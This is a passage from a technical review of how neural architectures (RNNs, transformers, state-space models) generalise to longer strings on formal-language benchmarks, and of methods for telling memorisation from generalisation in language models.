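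| Task | Level | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
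| Missing Duplicate | Context-sensitive | 52.3 | 55.2 | 100 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |

The three RNN designs roughly follow the Chomsky hierarchy, with a stack letting the network solve context-free tasks and a tape letting it solve context-sensitive ones. Exceptions include the Tape-RNN's scores of only about 58% on binary multiplication and on square roots. Transformers and LSTMs fit the hierarchy less well. Delétang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of some networks and found that, on Reverse String, the Stack-RNN used the textbook algorithm of pushing every symbol onto its stack until the input ended and then popping them one by one.

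They tested only up to a maximum length, so they do not claim that any network is correct at every length. They also cannot rule out that an architecture would succeed on another task at a higher level or fail on one at a lower level. Even when an architecture fails, some setting of its weights might solve the task.

Missing Duplicate illustrates this last point. The network is given a binary string of the form ww with one symbol hidden, such as 100110_1, and has to supply that symbol. It can do this without comparing the two halves, because ww always contains an even number of 1s, so the hidden symbol is 1 exactly when the number of visible 1s is odd. A two-state automaton can therefore solve the task. The simple RNN and the LSTM both learned parity perfectly, so they can represent this solution, but they didn't learn it when trained on Missing Duplicate. Another stack network in the study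 scored 100% on Missing Duplicate even with its stack cut to a single cell. This surprised Delétang and colleagues, but parity would explain it.

A transformer's result also depends on how it produces its output. In the main experiment, the transformer read the whole input and produced all the output symbols at once. When it produced one symbol at a time and could read the earlier ones, its best score rose from 52.8% to 100% on Duplicate String and fell from 91.9% to 40.4% on Bucket Sort.

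Delétang and colleagues also trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for up to ten million steps. Scores generally did not improve, and the researchers concluded that the Chomsky hierarchy sets a hard limit on what scaling can achieve. The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. On Even Pairs, five-layer transformers reached 97.5%, while those with 20 or 25 layers scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. Extra layers don't make such a simple task impossible, so the deeper networks must have failed to train properly.

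### FLaRe's two validation sets

In FLaRe, Butoi and colleagues tried to separate an architecture's inductive bias from its expressivity. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols in all 18 languages but used two validation sets. Validation results determine when to lower the learning rate, when to stop training and which version of the network to keep, but they don't directly update the weights. The short validation set also stops at 40 symbols, so the network gets no guidance on longer strings. The long set goes up to 80, which favours networks that stay accurate past 40.

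For inductive bias, the table shows the mean accuracy, in percent, of the ten networks that used the short set, and for expressivity, the best accuracy among the 40 that used the long set.

| Language | Transformer, mean / best | RNN, mean / best | LSTM, mean / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56 / 60 | 71 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Even Pairs | 99 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 83 / 100 |
| Majority | 97 / 100 | 90 / 95 | 95 / 100 |
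| Dyck-(2,3) | 70 / 82 | 95 / 100 | 91 / 98 |

The test has about ten strings for each length from 0 to 500, so 8% of them are within the training limit of 40 symbols. A network that is perfect up to that limit and guesses on longer strings would score 54%. The transformers' 56% on parity therefore shows almost no length generalisation. Majority was the only non-regular language on which any architecture reached 100%.

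The best of 40 networks will normally beat the mean of ten even if the validation set makes no difference, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure the effect of the longer validation strings. Comparing the means of both groups would isolate that effect. The label "expressivity" is also too strong, because every network still trained on the same 10,000 short strings. A low score may mean only that training failed to find a solution the architecture can express.

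### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that transformers fail on parity and that the best recurrent networks solve it. Their main rankings differ on Even Pairs, but one study ranks by best runs and the other by averages. The table gives both figures for each study.

| Even Pairs | RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues, best | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Delétang and colleagues, mean | 100 | 100 | 67.7 |
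| Butoi and colleagues, best | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Butoi and colleagues, mean | 60 | 83 | 99 |

In both studies, the best runs show that all three architectures can learn the task. The means rank the architectures in opposite orders, so differences in reporting don't explain the disagreement. Delétang and colleagues drew new strings throughout training and used recurrent networks with one layer and no dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Butoi and colleagues used a fixed set of 10,000 strings and five layers with dropout. Their transformers could attend only to earlier symbols, while those of Delétang and colleagues could attend to the whole string. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered.

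The best LSTM in FLaRe scored 95% at recognizing strings followed by # and their mirror image, while Delétang and colleagues' best LSTM scored 60.9% at writing the mirror image. The higher score doesn't show that FLaRe's LSTM is better at reversal, because FLaRe's test includes many invalid strings that a network can reject by their format.

### The BLISS index

Lan and colleagues combine the amount of training data and the length of the test in one number, the BLISS index:

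B = the largest b for which a network trained on 10ᴺ/b strings passes a test on the next 10ᴺ × b strings

They set N to 3. To reach B = 10 on aⁿbⁿ, a network has to train on 100 strings and pass a test of 10,000. In their experiment, the longest of the 100 training strings was a²⁰b²⁰, so the test ran from a²¹b²¹ to a¹⁰⁰²⁰b¹⁰⁰²⁰. The table gives the results with no error margin. A value below 1 means the network failed even when trained on 1,000 strings and tested on 1,000.

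| Language | LSTM | Stack-LSTM | Baby-NTM | MDLRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | <1 | <1 | 1 | 10 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | <1 | <1 | <1 | <1 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | <1 | <1 | <1 | 4 |
| Dyck-1 | <1 | <1 | <1 | 2 |
| Dyck-2 | <1 | <1 | <1 | <1 |

The Baby-NTM is a recurrent network with a tape-like memory. An evolutionary search produces the MDLRNN by minimising the network's description length plus its prediction loss, both in bits. This objective favours simple rules, which is one way to choose among the many rules that fit a small sample. The winning network for aⁿbⁿ had a single hidden unit, which worked as a counter, and it was still correct at n = 35,000. The comparison changes both the search method and the objective, so the objective may not explain the whole difference in results. The search also failed on three of the benchmark's six languages.

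The index has two weaknesses. First, raising b both shortens the training set and lengthens the test, so it's unclear from a low value which change caused the failure. Second, the Stack-LSTM and Baby-NTM had at most 2,050 memory cells, so a network that stores one item for each a would run out of space on aⁿbⁿ before reaching B = 4, even if it had learned the rule perfectly.

### Linear recurrent models and negative eigenvalues

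The older studies found that recurrent networks could solve parity and transformers could not. But parity is also a problem for some state-space models and other recurrent networks with linear updates. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1. If the network multiplies it by −1 for each 1 in the string and by 1 for each 0, the state's sign gives the parity. This requires a multiplier that depends on the input and can be negative.

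According to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), well-known state-space models lack either input-dependent multipliers or negative ones. Mamba's multipliers depend on the input but are never negative, while S4D's can be negative but are the same for every symbol. When the state contains many numbers, the multiplier is a matrix, and the relevant quantities are its *eigenvalues*, the factors by which it stretches or flips particular directions. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, which turn the state by a third of a circle.

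DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet multiply the state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 1 − β. Limiting β to 1, as is usual, keeps them from being negative, but raising the limit to 2 allows an eigenvalue of −1. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps two entries of the state, which a network needs to do to track objects as they change places. However, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that linear recurrent models are worse than transformers at recalling details from a long text because their state has a fixed size.

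In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track variables through Python sessions that only occasionally showed their values, and it generalised reliably. Transformers failed even when the sessions showed values often. The paper argues that linear models are also limited when state changes are random or partly hidden, because tracking the probabilities of the possible states requires a nonlinear step.

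The largest recent comparison is *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduces StateBench. Its strings are sequences of assignments to variables, and the network has to give the final values. The networks had 275 million parameters and were trained on strings of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on strings of up to 64,000.

| Assignments | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
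|---|---|---|
| A variable keeps its first value | Learned, but failed on longer sequences | Right up to 64,000 |
| New values overwrite old ones (x = 4, then x = 2) | Learned, but failed on longer sequences | Right up to 64,000 |
| Variables change by an amount (x = x + 5) | Failed on longer sequences | Right up to 64,000 |
| Variables swap values | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Learned, with partial success on longer sequences |

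On swaps, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues generalised to about ten times the training length, while the version without them failed as soon as sequences became longer than in training. This fits the theory, but both versions also succeeded when variables changed by an amount. That result conflicts with an earlier proof that such models need negative eigenvalues for parity. The new paper traces the conflict to the proof's assumption of exact arithmetic. With exact numbers and no negative eigenvalues, the state can't keep alternating between two values on a string of a's. Rounding can make it alternate, and the paper constructs a network that uses this to recognise strings with an even number of a's.

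The earlier impossibility result therefore doesn't cover networks that round their numbers. Whether the trained networks learned to count in this way is less clear. StateBench makes these sequences from swaps, replacing each swap with the changes that produce the same values. If the variables hold 4, 9, 10 and 37, a change of +27 can only turn 10 into 37, so the last change to a variable reveals its final value. A network could use this shortcut instead of adding up the changes, though random changes would prevent that.

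### Which languages transformers generalise to

The Chomsky hierarchy predicts transformers' results poorly. Transformers fail on parity, which is regular, and succeed on Majority, which is not. A better predictor is whether a language can be recognised by a program in *C-RASP*, a small programming language based on counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare sums of such counts and use the result as a condition for further counting. To recognise D₄, for example, a program checks that the number of a's minus the number of b's always lies between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under an idealised learning procedure, transformers generalise to longer strings on every language with a C-RASP program. Experiments suggest that they usually fail on languages without one.

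In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which regular languages have such a program. They also give an algorithm that decides this for any regular language, so a tester can make a prediction before training a model. One of their examples compares two similar-looking languages, (ab + bbaa)\*, which consists of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and (ab + aabb)\*. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to longer ones much better on the first.

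Counting explains the difference. Let the height at each position be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In (ab + bbaa)\*, every dip below zero passes through −1, −2 and −1 again, so whenever the height returns to 0, the string has visited −1 exactly twice as often as −2. The forbidden block ba breaks this pattern because it visits −1 once and never reaches −2. The same kind of count fails for (ab + aabb)\*, because the invalid string abaababb visits heights 0, 1 and 2 the same number of times as the valid string aabbaabb.

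C-RASP predicts successes less reliably than failures. A C-RASP program can recognise Dyck-(2,3) by counting the brackets of each type separately at each depth, but the best transformer in FLaRe scored only 82% on it. C-RASP can also express the easiest StateBench task, in which variables never change, yet transformers failed to generalise on that task too. The guarantee assumes ideal learning, which gradient descent on a limited sample may not achieve.

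### How long the training strings need to be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't specify how long. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a bound on that length for the simplest programs. If a C-RASP program has one layer and uses numbers up to T, examples of every string up to a length proportional to T² are enough to identify it. The paper also gives a much larger bound for a restricted class of two-layer programs.

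For two-layer programs, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians have known to be impossible since 1970. The result extends to transformers with two or more layers whose attention can use more precision on longer strings. At fixed precision, a length exponential in the size of the transformer is always enough, and in the worst case it is necessary. A particular language may need far less, but no standard training length, whether 40 or 4,000, can guarantee that a network has been trained on long enough strings.

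The number of training strings also matters, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows how it trades off against their length. One of the paper's tasks is to detect whether all the letters of an alphabet have appeared. With 15 letters, a random string of 15 symbols contains all of them about once in 335,000 draws. The chance rises to 9% at 30 symbols and 78% at 60. A training set of 4,000 strings of 15 symbols will almost certainly include none with all 15 letters, while 1,000 strings of 60 symbols, the same amount of text, will include about 780.

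They prove a general version of this for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Just above the minimum training length, slightly longer training strings can make up for having exponentially fewer of them, but beyond a certain point extra length hardly helps. Experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern on test strings five times as long as those in training. The constants in the bounds are too large to give a usable number for a real network.

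Older experiments also show the effect of training length. Delétang and colleagues' Stack-RNN failed to learn reversal when its training strings had fewer than ten symbols. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers led to success on 60-digit ones. A single training length can therefore make an architecture look worse than it is, so testers should try several.

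### Position encodings

A transformer that processes the whole string at once can't distinguish ab from ba without information about each symbol's position. If each position has its own code, a network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols is not trained on the code for position 41. Delétang and colleagues found that the activations in a transformer's first layer looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. They tried five position encodings and reported the best one for each task. Butoi and colleagues used only the classic sine-wave encoding, so their results provide little evidence about transformers with other encodings.

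The choice of positional encoding can make a large difference. On StateBench, transformers with rotary encodings, which represent position by rotating vectors, maintained their performance up to about ten times the training length. Transformers with no encoding failed once sequences exceeded the training length, although they could still detect order to some extent because each position could attend only to earlier ones.

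Better encodings can't fix every problem with length. Delétang and colleagues found that the transformer that scored 61.9% on Cycle Navigation averaged over the moves, which gives the proportion of each kind instead of the number. One extra step to the right changes the average by 5% in a string of 20 moves but by 0.2% in a string of 500, so the five possible answers become harder to tell apart as strings get longer.

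### Seeds, selection and the best run

Networks trained from different random seeds can perform very differently on long strings. *PAR* (2026) adds a recurrent loop to pretrained transformers and tests them on rearrangements of five objects. For each of three backbones with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the best seed still gave perfect accuracy at length 256, and most of the spread in results came from seeds that failed to extrapolate. A mean accuracy of 70% might then not be close to any single network's accuracy.

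The best score depends heavily on the number of runs. If an architecture finds the right rule in one run out of ten, the chance of at least one success is 47% with six runs, 65% with ten and 99% with 40. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports the best of three seeds and two learning rates for one of its parity models. Delétang and colleagues report the best score over all seeds and settings, which means 30 runs per task for the simple RNN, 150 for the transformer and 180 for the Tape-RNN. On Missing Duplicate, the Tape-RNN's best score was 100%, but its mean was 66%. The share of runs that succeed would be more informative than the best score or the mean.

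If the tester uses scores at length 500 to choose a network, a learning rate or a training objective, those scores no longer measure generalisation to unfamiliar lengths. Butoi and colleagues partly have this problem, since they pick the training objective with the highest mean on the test set and then report that mean. A cleaner design would train on strings of up to 40 symbols, select on strings of 41 to 80 and report results only for longer ones.

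### Finite tests and small networks

A network can pass a test on strings of one length and fail on longer ones. Lan and colleagues describe a study that trained LSTMs on strings of up to 50 symbols, tested them on up to 100, and concluded that they had learned balanced brackets. A later study found errors at lengths under 1,000. Small errors add up when every step depends on the one before. If a network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing track at each symbol and never recovers, it is right on 95% of strings with 500 symbols but on only 0.2% of those with 64,000. Plotting accuracy against length would show this decline, which a single average can hide.

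Most of these experiments also test each architecture with very small networks. Those in FLaRe have about 64,000 parameters. Butoi and colleagues tried larger ones, which in most cases did no better. The transformers on StateBench were more than 4,000 times as large as FLaRe's networks and still couldn't fully learn to follow swaps. In *PAR*, fixed-depth transformers with up to 7 billion parameters stayed close to chance on a similar task. Transformers of widely different sizes therefore seem to fail at following long series of rearrangements in a single pass.

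Writing out intermediate steps helps a model, but does not always let it handle much longer strings. In *PAR*, a model trained to write out its steps was perfect at the training lengths but did no better than chance at eight times those lengths, even though in theory written steps give a transformer enough working memory for the task.

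## Telling memorisation from generalisation

When a network trained on balanced brackets writes `(())()`, the output alone doesn't show how the network produced it. The network may have stored this exact string during training, or it may have learned to keep track of open brackets. It may also have stored `(())` and `()` separately and joined them, since joining two balanced strings always gives another balanced string.

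If the string was not in the training set, the network can't have recalled it whole, but it may have either joined stored pieces or learned the grammar's rules. A network that joins stored pieces can write any number of unseen balanced strings, but it fails when a string must nest more deeply than any piece it has stored.

A tester can make the test harder by withholding some word combinations from training. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial language whose 250 words fall into five categories of 50. Any word from category M can come before any word from category N, which gives 2,500 valid pairs, and categories P and Q combine in the same way. The training data omits some of these pairs but includes their words in other pairs, so a model that predicts a withheld pair must have learned something about the categories.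 This tests only a rule about neighbouring words. Testing a rule that links distant symbols would require withholding combinations of those symbols.

### Three measures of memorisation

Success on a training string is ambiguous too, because a model that knows the rule doesn't need to recall anything. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* compares three ways to measure how far a model has memorised a training string s. All three use cross-entropy loss, and two of them need a second model, trained in the same way on the same data without s. The definitions use four numbers:

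- T is the loss on s of the model that trained on it, after a given number of epochs (passes through the training data).
- H is the second model's loss on s after the same number of epochs.
- B is the second model's best (lowest) loss on s at any epoch.
- τ is a threshold that the tester chooses.

| Measure | The model has memorised s if | Score if so (otherwise 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | T < τ | 1 |
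| Counterfactual memorisation | T < H | (H − T)/H |
| Contextual memorisation | T < B | (B − T)/B |

With a training loss of 0.3, a held-out loss of 0.8 at the same epoch, a best held-out loss of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, the recollection score is 0 because 0.3 is above the threshold. The counterfactual score is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.625, and the contextual score is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.4.

The next table places this case, at epoch 20, in an invented course of training.

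| Epoch | T | H | Recollection | Counterfactual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The second model's loss on s falls while it learns the language, then rises once it starts to overfit the other strings. Between epochs 15 and 20, the counterfactual score triples, mostly because the second model gets worse. This score is 1 − T/H, where H is the second model's current loss on s. The contextual score avoids the effect of overfitting by replacing H with B, the second model's lowest loss on s. Because B is at most H, the contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score.

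The paper uses *contextual learning* to mean whatever a model can learn about s from other strings, including local patterns as well as the intended rule. In the digit language discussed earlier, a model that knew the six permitted chunks but not their order would predict unseen strings fairly well, and that knowledge would count as contextual learning. A contextual score of 0 therefore means that the model did not benefit from recalling s in particular, but it doesn't show that the model knows the rule.

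A high score can also include some generalisation. If s is the only training string that uses a certain rule, the second model cannot learn that rule. The first model may learn it from s and apply it correctly elsewhere, but the benefit on s still counts as memorisation. The researchers found a related effect when they added single strings to the training data. Each added string lowered the loss on test strings with similar derivations, but the loss on test strings with very different derivations fell only slightly or rose.

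### Why a fixed threshold misleads

Recollection takes the least computation to measure because it needs no second model, but a suitable threshold depends on how predictable the language is. Two of the paper's languages, L₁ and L₂, show this because they have the same rules and differ only in their probabilities. Every string has 72 digits, and deriving it takes 36 choices between two options. In L₁ the options are equally likely, while in L₂ they have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

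If each digit is one token, a model with perfect knowledge of L₁ has a loss of 36 × ln 2 ÷ 72 = 0.35 on every string. For L₂, a perfect model's loss averages 0.10 and is below 0.2 on about 97% of randomly drawn strings. With τ = 0.2, a perfect model would therefore count as having memorised almost all the L₂ strings and none of the L₁ strings, even if it had never seen any of them.

The experiments showed the same pattern. At the epoch with the lowest average test loss, the recollection measure with τ = 0.2 showed no memorisation in the high-entropy (less predictable) language and almost total memorisation in the low-entropy one. This difference may reflect the languages themselves more than what the model had stored.

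### Rare strings first or common strings first

The researchers fine-tuned 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ten languages defined by probabilistic context-free grammars. They trained each model for 50 epochs on sets of 16 to 1,024 strings. Most of the detailed results come from Mistral-7B.

One experiment tracked three strings from L₂ with different frequencies in the training data. By the recollection measure, the model memorised the most common string at epoch 6, the next most common at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed this order. On a second language, the results were similar, except that two strings tied on the counterfactual measure.

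The reversal makes sense because a common string shares most of its rules with other strings, so a model can predict it well without training on it. In L₂, the most common string has an ideal loss of 0.026, compared with 0.148 for a string that takes the unlikely option three times. The model has to reach a much lower loss on the common string to do better than it could by learning only from the other strings.

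The measures also responded differently to larger training sets. Recollection increased, but counterfactual and contextual memorisation decreased because the second model also learned the language better. A report that a model "memorised more" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### Does good learning require memorisation?

At the epoch with the lowest average test loss, Mistral-7B had memorised nearly all training strings from the high-entropy language and a sizeable share from the low-entropy one, by both the counterfactual and contextual measures. The researchers conclude that some memorisation is unavoidable when a model learns a language optimally.

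"Unavoidable" is too strong, because the result is experimental and not a proof. The share of memorised strings counts every string with a score above 0, however small. A model trained repeatedly on a small sample will usually fit those strings slightly better than new ones, so the share can be large even when memorisation has little effect on the model's predictions. The average score is more informative, and it was also above 0 at the best epoch.

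*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) is compatible with *Understanding the Interplay*, although their results seem opposed. It trained diffusion models, which generate a string by gradually removing noise from it, on an artificial hierarchical language. With 4,096 or 16,384 training strings, the models got their error rate below 15% before they started to memorise, and the number of training steps before memorisation began grew in proportion to training set size. But the paper counts memorisation as starting when the validation loss rises, and *Understanding the Interplay* found that individual strings can reach a positive memorisation score before then.

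The same researchers also tried to reduce memorisation during training. After each epoch, their *memorisation-aware training* measures the share of test strings on which the loss has risen. It then leaves out the same share of training strings, lowest loss first, and brings a string back if the model begins to forget it. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced contextual memorisation, made the loss more even across test strings and used less data, with a similar or lower average test loss. Removing duplicates from the training data worked less well.

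This method uses test strings to control training, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a separate validation set and found similar or lower memorisation. When they trained models from scratch on six datasets of ordinary text, the method made the loss more even on all six but slightly raised the average loss on five.

### Estimating the held-out loss

Training a second model for every string is expensive. With 1,024 different training strings, it takes 1,024 additional training runs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, had already found a cheaper method when they adapted the counterfactual measure from Vitaly Feldman's 2020 work on memorised labels in classification. They defined it as

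mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

They trained 400 small transformers per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 of the models had therefore seen any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models gave an estimate for every document. *TRAP* (2026) shows that even two models, each trained on a random half of the data, give an unbiased but very noisy estimate.

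For documents with near-duplicates in the training data, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the memorisation score and the number of near-duplicates. A model trained without one copy can still learn the text from the others, so the score stays low. This makes the score useful for finding rare private information, but it can mislead a tester who wants to know whether a model has learned a rule, because a model that copies from a cluster of similar strings may have a low score on each of them. *Understanding the Interplay* avoids part of this problem by removing all exact copies of s, but strings that differ slightly from s can remain.

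To avoid retraining, that paper replaces the second model's loss on s with the first model's loss on a test string of the same frequency. Neither model has trained on the string it is predicting, and strings of equal frequency had similar losses on average. The researchers compared this approximation with retraining for three models, three languages and four training set sizes. The approximation closely matched the retraining results, and its error shrank as the training sets grew.

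The approximation can fail when equally frequent strings are not equally hard to learn, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. For example, two strings from L₂ that each take the unlikely option once have the same probability. But one may take it at the top of the derivation, where it changes the order of long sections, and the other at the bottom, where it produces 123 instead of 312. In a random training set of 16 strings, 123 appears in this role about six times on average, while the unlikely order at the top is absent from 44% of such sets. The model will probably learn the unlikely digits long before the unlikely order, so neither string is a good substitute for the other.

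Errors in approximating the best held-out loss also change the score more when that loss is small. Suppose a common string has a training loss of 0.025 and a true best held-out loss of 0.03, which gives a contextual score of 0.17. Approximating the held-out loss as 0.05 would raise the score to 0.5, and approximating it as 0.02 would lower the score to 0.

Frequency does not help distinguish memorisation from generalisation when every string is equally likely, as in L₁, or occurs only once, as most long sentences do. A tester could instead match strings by length and derivation, which are easy to measure with a grammar.

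*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) borrows a method from economics called *difference-in-differences*, which needs only one training run with saved checkpoints. Suppose the loss on the strings in one batch falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while the model trains on that batch, and the loss on strings outside the training data meanwhile falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is reasonable if one generator draws all the strings and the tester assigns them at random. The result is an average for the batch, so it doesn't identify which strings the model has memorised.

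### Using another model as the reference

None of these methods works for a closed model whose training data and checkpoints are secret. Even for an open model, retraining may cost too much. *Understanding the Interplay* therefore suggests comparing the model with one trained on a different corpus. If the other model predicts the text equally well, the text may simply be predictable.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 strings that earlier work had classified as memorised by Pythia-1B, using OLMo-1B as the reference. OLMo reproduced 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and on 39% it did at least as well as Pythia. Many were lists of consecutive dates or numbered variables, which a model can continue without having seen them.

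But different corpora can contain the same text. In the paper's examples, both models perfectly reproduced a Bible passage and a long cryptographic checksum from a snippet of web code. Nobody can work out a checksum from the surrounding words, so both models had almost certainly memorised it. The comparison is safer for strings from a private random grammar.

### Seen and unseen automata problems

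A more common approach compares a model's accuracy on published problems with its accuracy on new ones. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) does this with DFA construction problems. Each problem describes a regular language in words or with a *regular expression*, a formula that defines a language, and the model has to list the states and transitions of a matching DFA.

They collected 90 problems with solutions available online and created 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new ones by hand, using combinations of constraints or stories about chess openings and fruit juice. For each of the other 120, a program drew a random automaton and converted it into a regular expression. The researchers searched textbooks, websites and code repositories for matches, but say they can't rule out every overlap with the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models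 answered directly.

| Problems | Number | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about automata theory | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Published DFA problems | 90 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| New DFA problems | 180 | 20.7 | 59.1 | 29.3 |

The last row combines the handmade and generated problems. Its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 180 (GPT-5.1's exact score, 20.67%, would be 37.2 problems), so some problems may be missing from the scores.

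Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models' success on such tasks mainly reflects memorisation. That would explain the drop of 30 to 64 points, but so would a difference in difficulty. The published problems include standard exercises such as recognising strings that end in ab, which takes only three states. The researchers classify 65 of the new problems as medium and 74 as hard. Among the generated problems, medium means 6 to 12 states and hard means 13 or more.

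Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones, whether or not it has seen them before. If the published set were 90% easy and 10% medium, the model would score 91.5% on it. On the new set, with 41 easy, 65 medium and 74 hard problems, it would score 51.5%, a 40-point drop due to the harder mix of problems rather than memorisation.

The paper's main example has the same weakness. All three models solved a published problem, in which the third symbol from the end must be a, and failed on a new one that Shelat and colleagues consider closely related. In the new problem, the fourth symbol from the end must be a, and bb must not appear before any a. The smallest DFA has 8 states for the published problem and 17 for the new one.

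The models' responses to hints also suggest that difficulty matters. When the researchers gave up to three hints after wrong answers, the models solved all the easy problems they had first got wrong, but left 39% to 54% of the difficult ones unsolved. All of these problems were new, so novelty alone can't explain the difference.

The generated problems may be new only in their wording. One of the paper's examples is `b*a(a+ba)*bb(a+b)* + b*bb*a(a+b)*`, where + means "or". It matches strings that start with b and contain an a, or start with a and contain bb. A DFA for this language needs only five states, and the plain description could be a textbook exercise. If a model fails here, the cause may be the long expression rather than an unfamiliar language.

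The models could also output only 4,000 tokens, and the "chain-of-thought" prompts told them to think internally without writing down any reasoning. These prompts didn't help, but that is weak evidence about whether written reasoning would. Grok, which had by far the best score on the new problems, was the only one of the three models tested in a version designed for reasoning.

### What matched difficulty would require

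A fair comparison needs new problems that are as hard as the published ones. For DFA construction, the tester can match the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length and type of the description, and then compare accuracy on new and published problems within each matched group. Matching is difficult for the easiest problems, because there are few small automata and textbooks cover many of them. Textbook languages also tend to have short descriptions in words, unlike most random automata of the same size.

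Another way to measure a problem's difficulty is to count how many other models solve it. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends reference models that are older than the benchmark or have a verifiably clean training set. Neither option helps much with textbook automata, which are older than any language model and probably appear in every large corpus. Students who have not taken a course on automata, or small networks trained from scratch, would make a better reference group.

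Matching new problems to published ones on a noisy measure of difficulty can by itself create a gap between their scores. If the new problems are harder on average, some will look as easy as the published ones only because they were solved by luck. Their scores will tend to fall on a second test, which could look like evidence of memorisation. Testing each problem many times before matching reduces this *regression to the mean*.

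A tester can also predict accuracy from a problem's measurable features and look for problems that turn out easier than predicted. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) does this for software tasks and treats unexpected ease as a possible sign that the model is familiar with the task. However, a textbook language may be easier because of a feature the prediction leaves out, such as a simple verbal description.

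Comparing two versions of the same problem avoids much of the matching. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests each model on both the original wording and a paraphrase. It argues that comparing models by training date is misleading because newer models are both more likely to have seen an item and more capable.

Paraphrases can also differ in difficulty. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs in English test items with synonyms. On three tests of context or general knowledge, this typically lowered the accuracy of four open models by 16% to 28% of its original value. But the synonyms were rarer words on average, so the new sentences may have been harder for the models to process. Renaming an automaton's symbols at least leaves the smallest DFA unchanged.

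If the tester can train the model, random assignment controls for difficulty better than any matching. The tester fine-tunes the model on a random half of a set of new automata and tests it on both halves, much as Spiesberger and colleagues did with existing benchmarks. The two halves are equally hard on average, so a large difference in accuracy must come from the training. This measures the effect of a known amount of exposure, but not how much an existing closed model relies on memory.

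### Novelty of generated strings

When a model generates strings, the tester can check whether they appear in the training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues argued in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023) that generated text is clear evidence of a linguistic ability only if it is both well formed and new. A model can produce new text at random and well-formed text by copying, so neither property alone shows that it has learned the rules.

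One study measured novelty with *n-grams*, sequences of n neighbouring words. Because some repetition is normal, it used human-written text from the same source as the training data as a baseline. In the human text from Wikipedia, 6% of the two-word sequences were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the output of models trained on Wikipedia articles. For sequences of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text, but GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of over 1,000 words. Changing the sampling settings to produce more novel text also lowered its quality, so a test has to measure both.

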